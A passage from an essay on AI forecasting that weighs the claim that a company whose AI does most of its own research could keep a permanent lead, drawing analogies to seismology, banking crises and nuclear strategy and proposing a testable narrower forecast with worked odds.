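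All three fields are imperfect guides to claims about AI. Seismologists can pool data from hundreds of faults, but only a handful of companies are competing for the lead in AI, and they watch and copy one another. Economists can study dozens of banking crises, but a permanent lead in AI could happen at most once. Nuclear strategists know what counts as first use, but the trigger in the claim about AI has no clear starting point, and the people who would have to identify it work for companies with a stake in the answer.

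Belief in the claim could also affect whether it comes true. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. If they did so because they feared a runaway lead, the lead might never appear, and nobody would learn whether the fear was justified. If companies raced ahead because they believed the winner would keep its lead permanently, research might speed up for that reason alone. Critics of nuclear escalation theory face the same difficulty when they interpret the eighty years in which nuclear weapons have not been used.

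Clear definitions would leave less room for argument, though Narayanan and Kapoor give a warning example from Metaculus. More than 1,300 forecasters there together put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 percent. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the forecast but think the definition is too weak for the answer to matter much to policy.

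Forecasters could avoid this by publishing a narrower version of the claim about leads. They might count AI as doing most AI research once people steer or contribute to fewer than half of a company's code changes, and then forecast whether the company's closest rival will be more than a year behind two years later. Suppose a believer gives this a probability of 40 percent and a sceptic gives it 5 percent. If the rival was that far behind, the odds would shift towards the believer by a factor of 8, and if not, they would shift towards the sceptic by a factor of about 1.6. The result would not show whether such a lead could last, but both sides would have agreed beforehand on what counted as evidence.
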